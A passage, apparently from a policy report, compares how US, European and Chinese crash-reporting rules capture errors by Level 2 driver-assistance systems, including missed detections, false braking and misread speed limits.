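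| Systems covered | Level 2, on within the last 30 seconds | Level 2 approved under the regulation, on within the last 5 seconds | Level 2, in use | Anything classified as AI |
| Near misses | No | No, but yearly counts of system shutdowns | Not by name, but quarterly counts of shutdowns and an open category | If the press covers them |
| Mileage | No | Yes, yearly | Yes, quarterly | No |
| Publication | Yes, with redactions | Not required | Not required | Yes |

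Europe and China ask manufacturers for mileage and an investigation of the cause, the two most obvious gaps in the US data, but the public sees little of either. The US publishes crash reports, though they often lack a usable cause.

Missed detections are the errors most likely to appear in all three official systems, because they can lead directly to serious crashes. Authorities learn of false detections mainly when the car brakes in response and another vehicle hits it. China's broad definition of a crash should capture the most of these collisions, including minor ones that neither the US nor Europe would count.

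A misread speed limit usually leaves no trace in any of the three. If it contributes to a crash, the Chinese and European reports could reveal it, provided the car recorded the reading. Context errors are even harder to identify because investigators would also need to know where the sign stood and which lane the software assigned it to.
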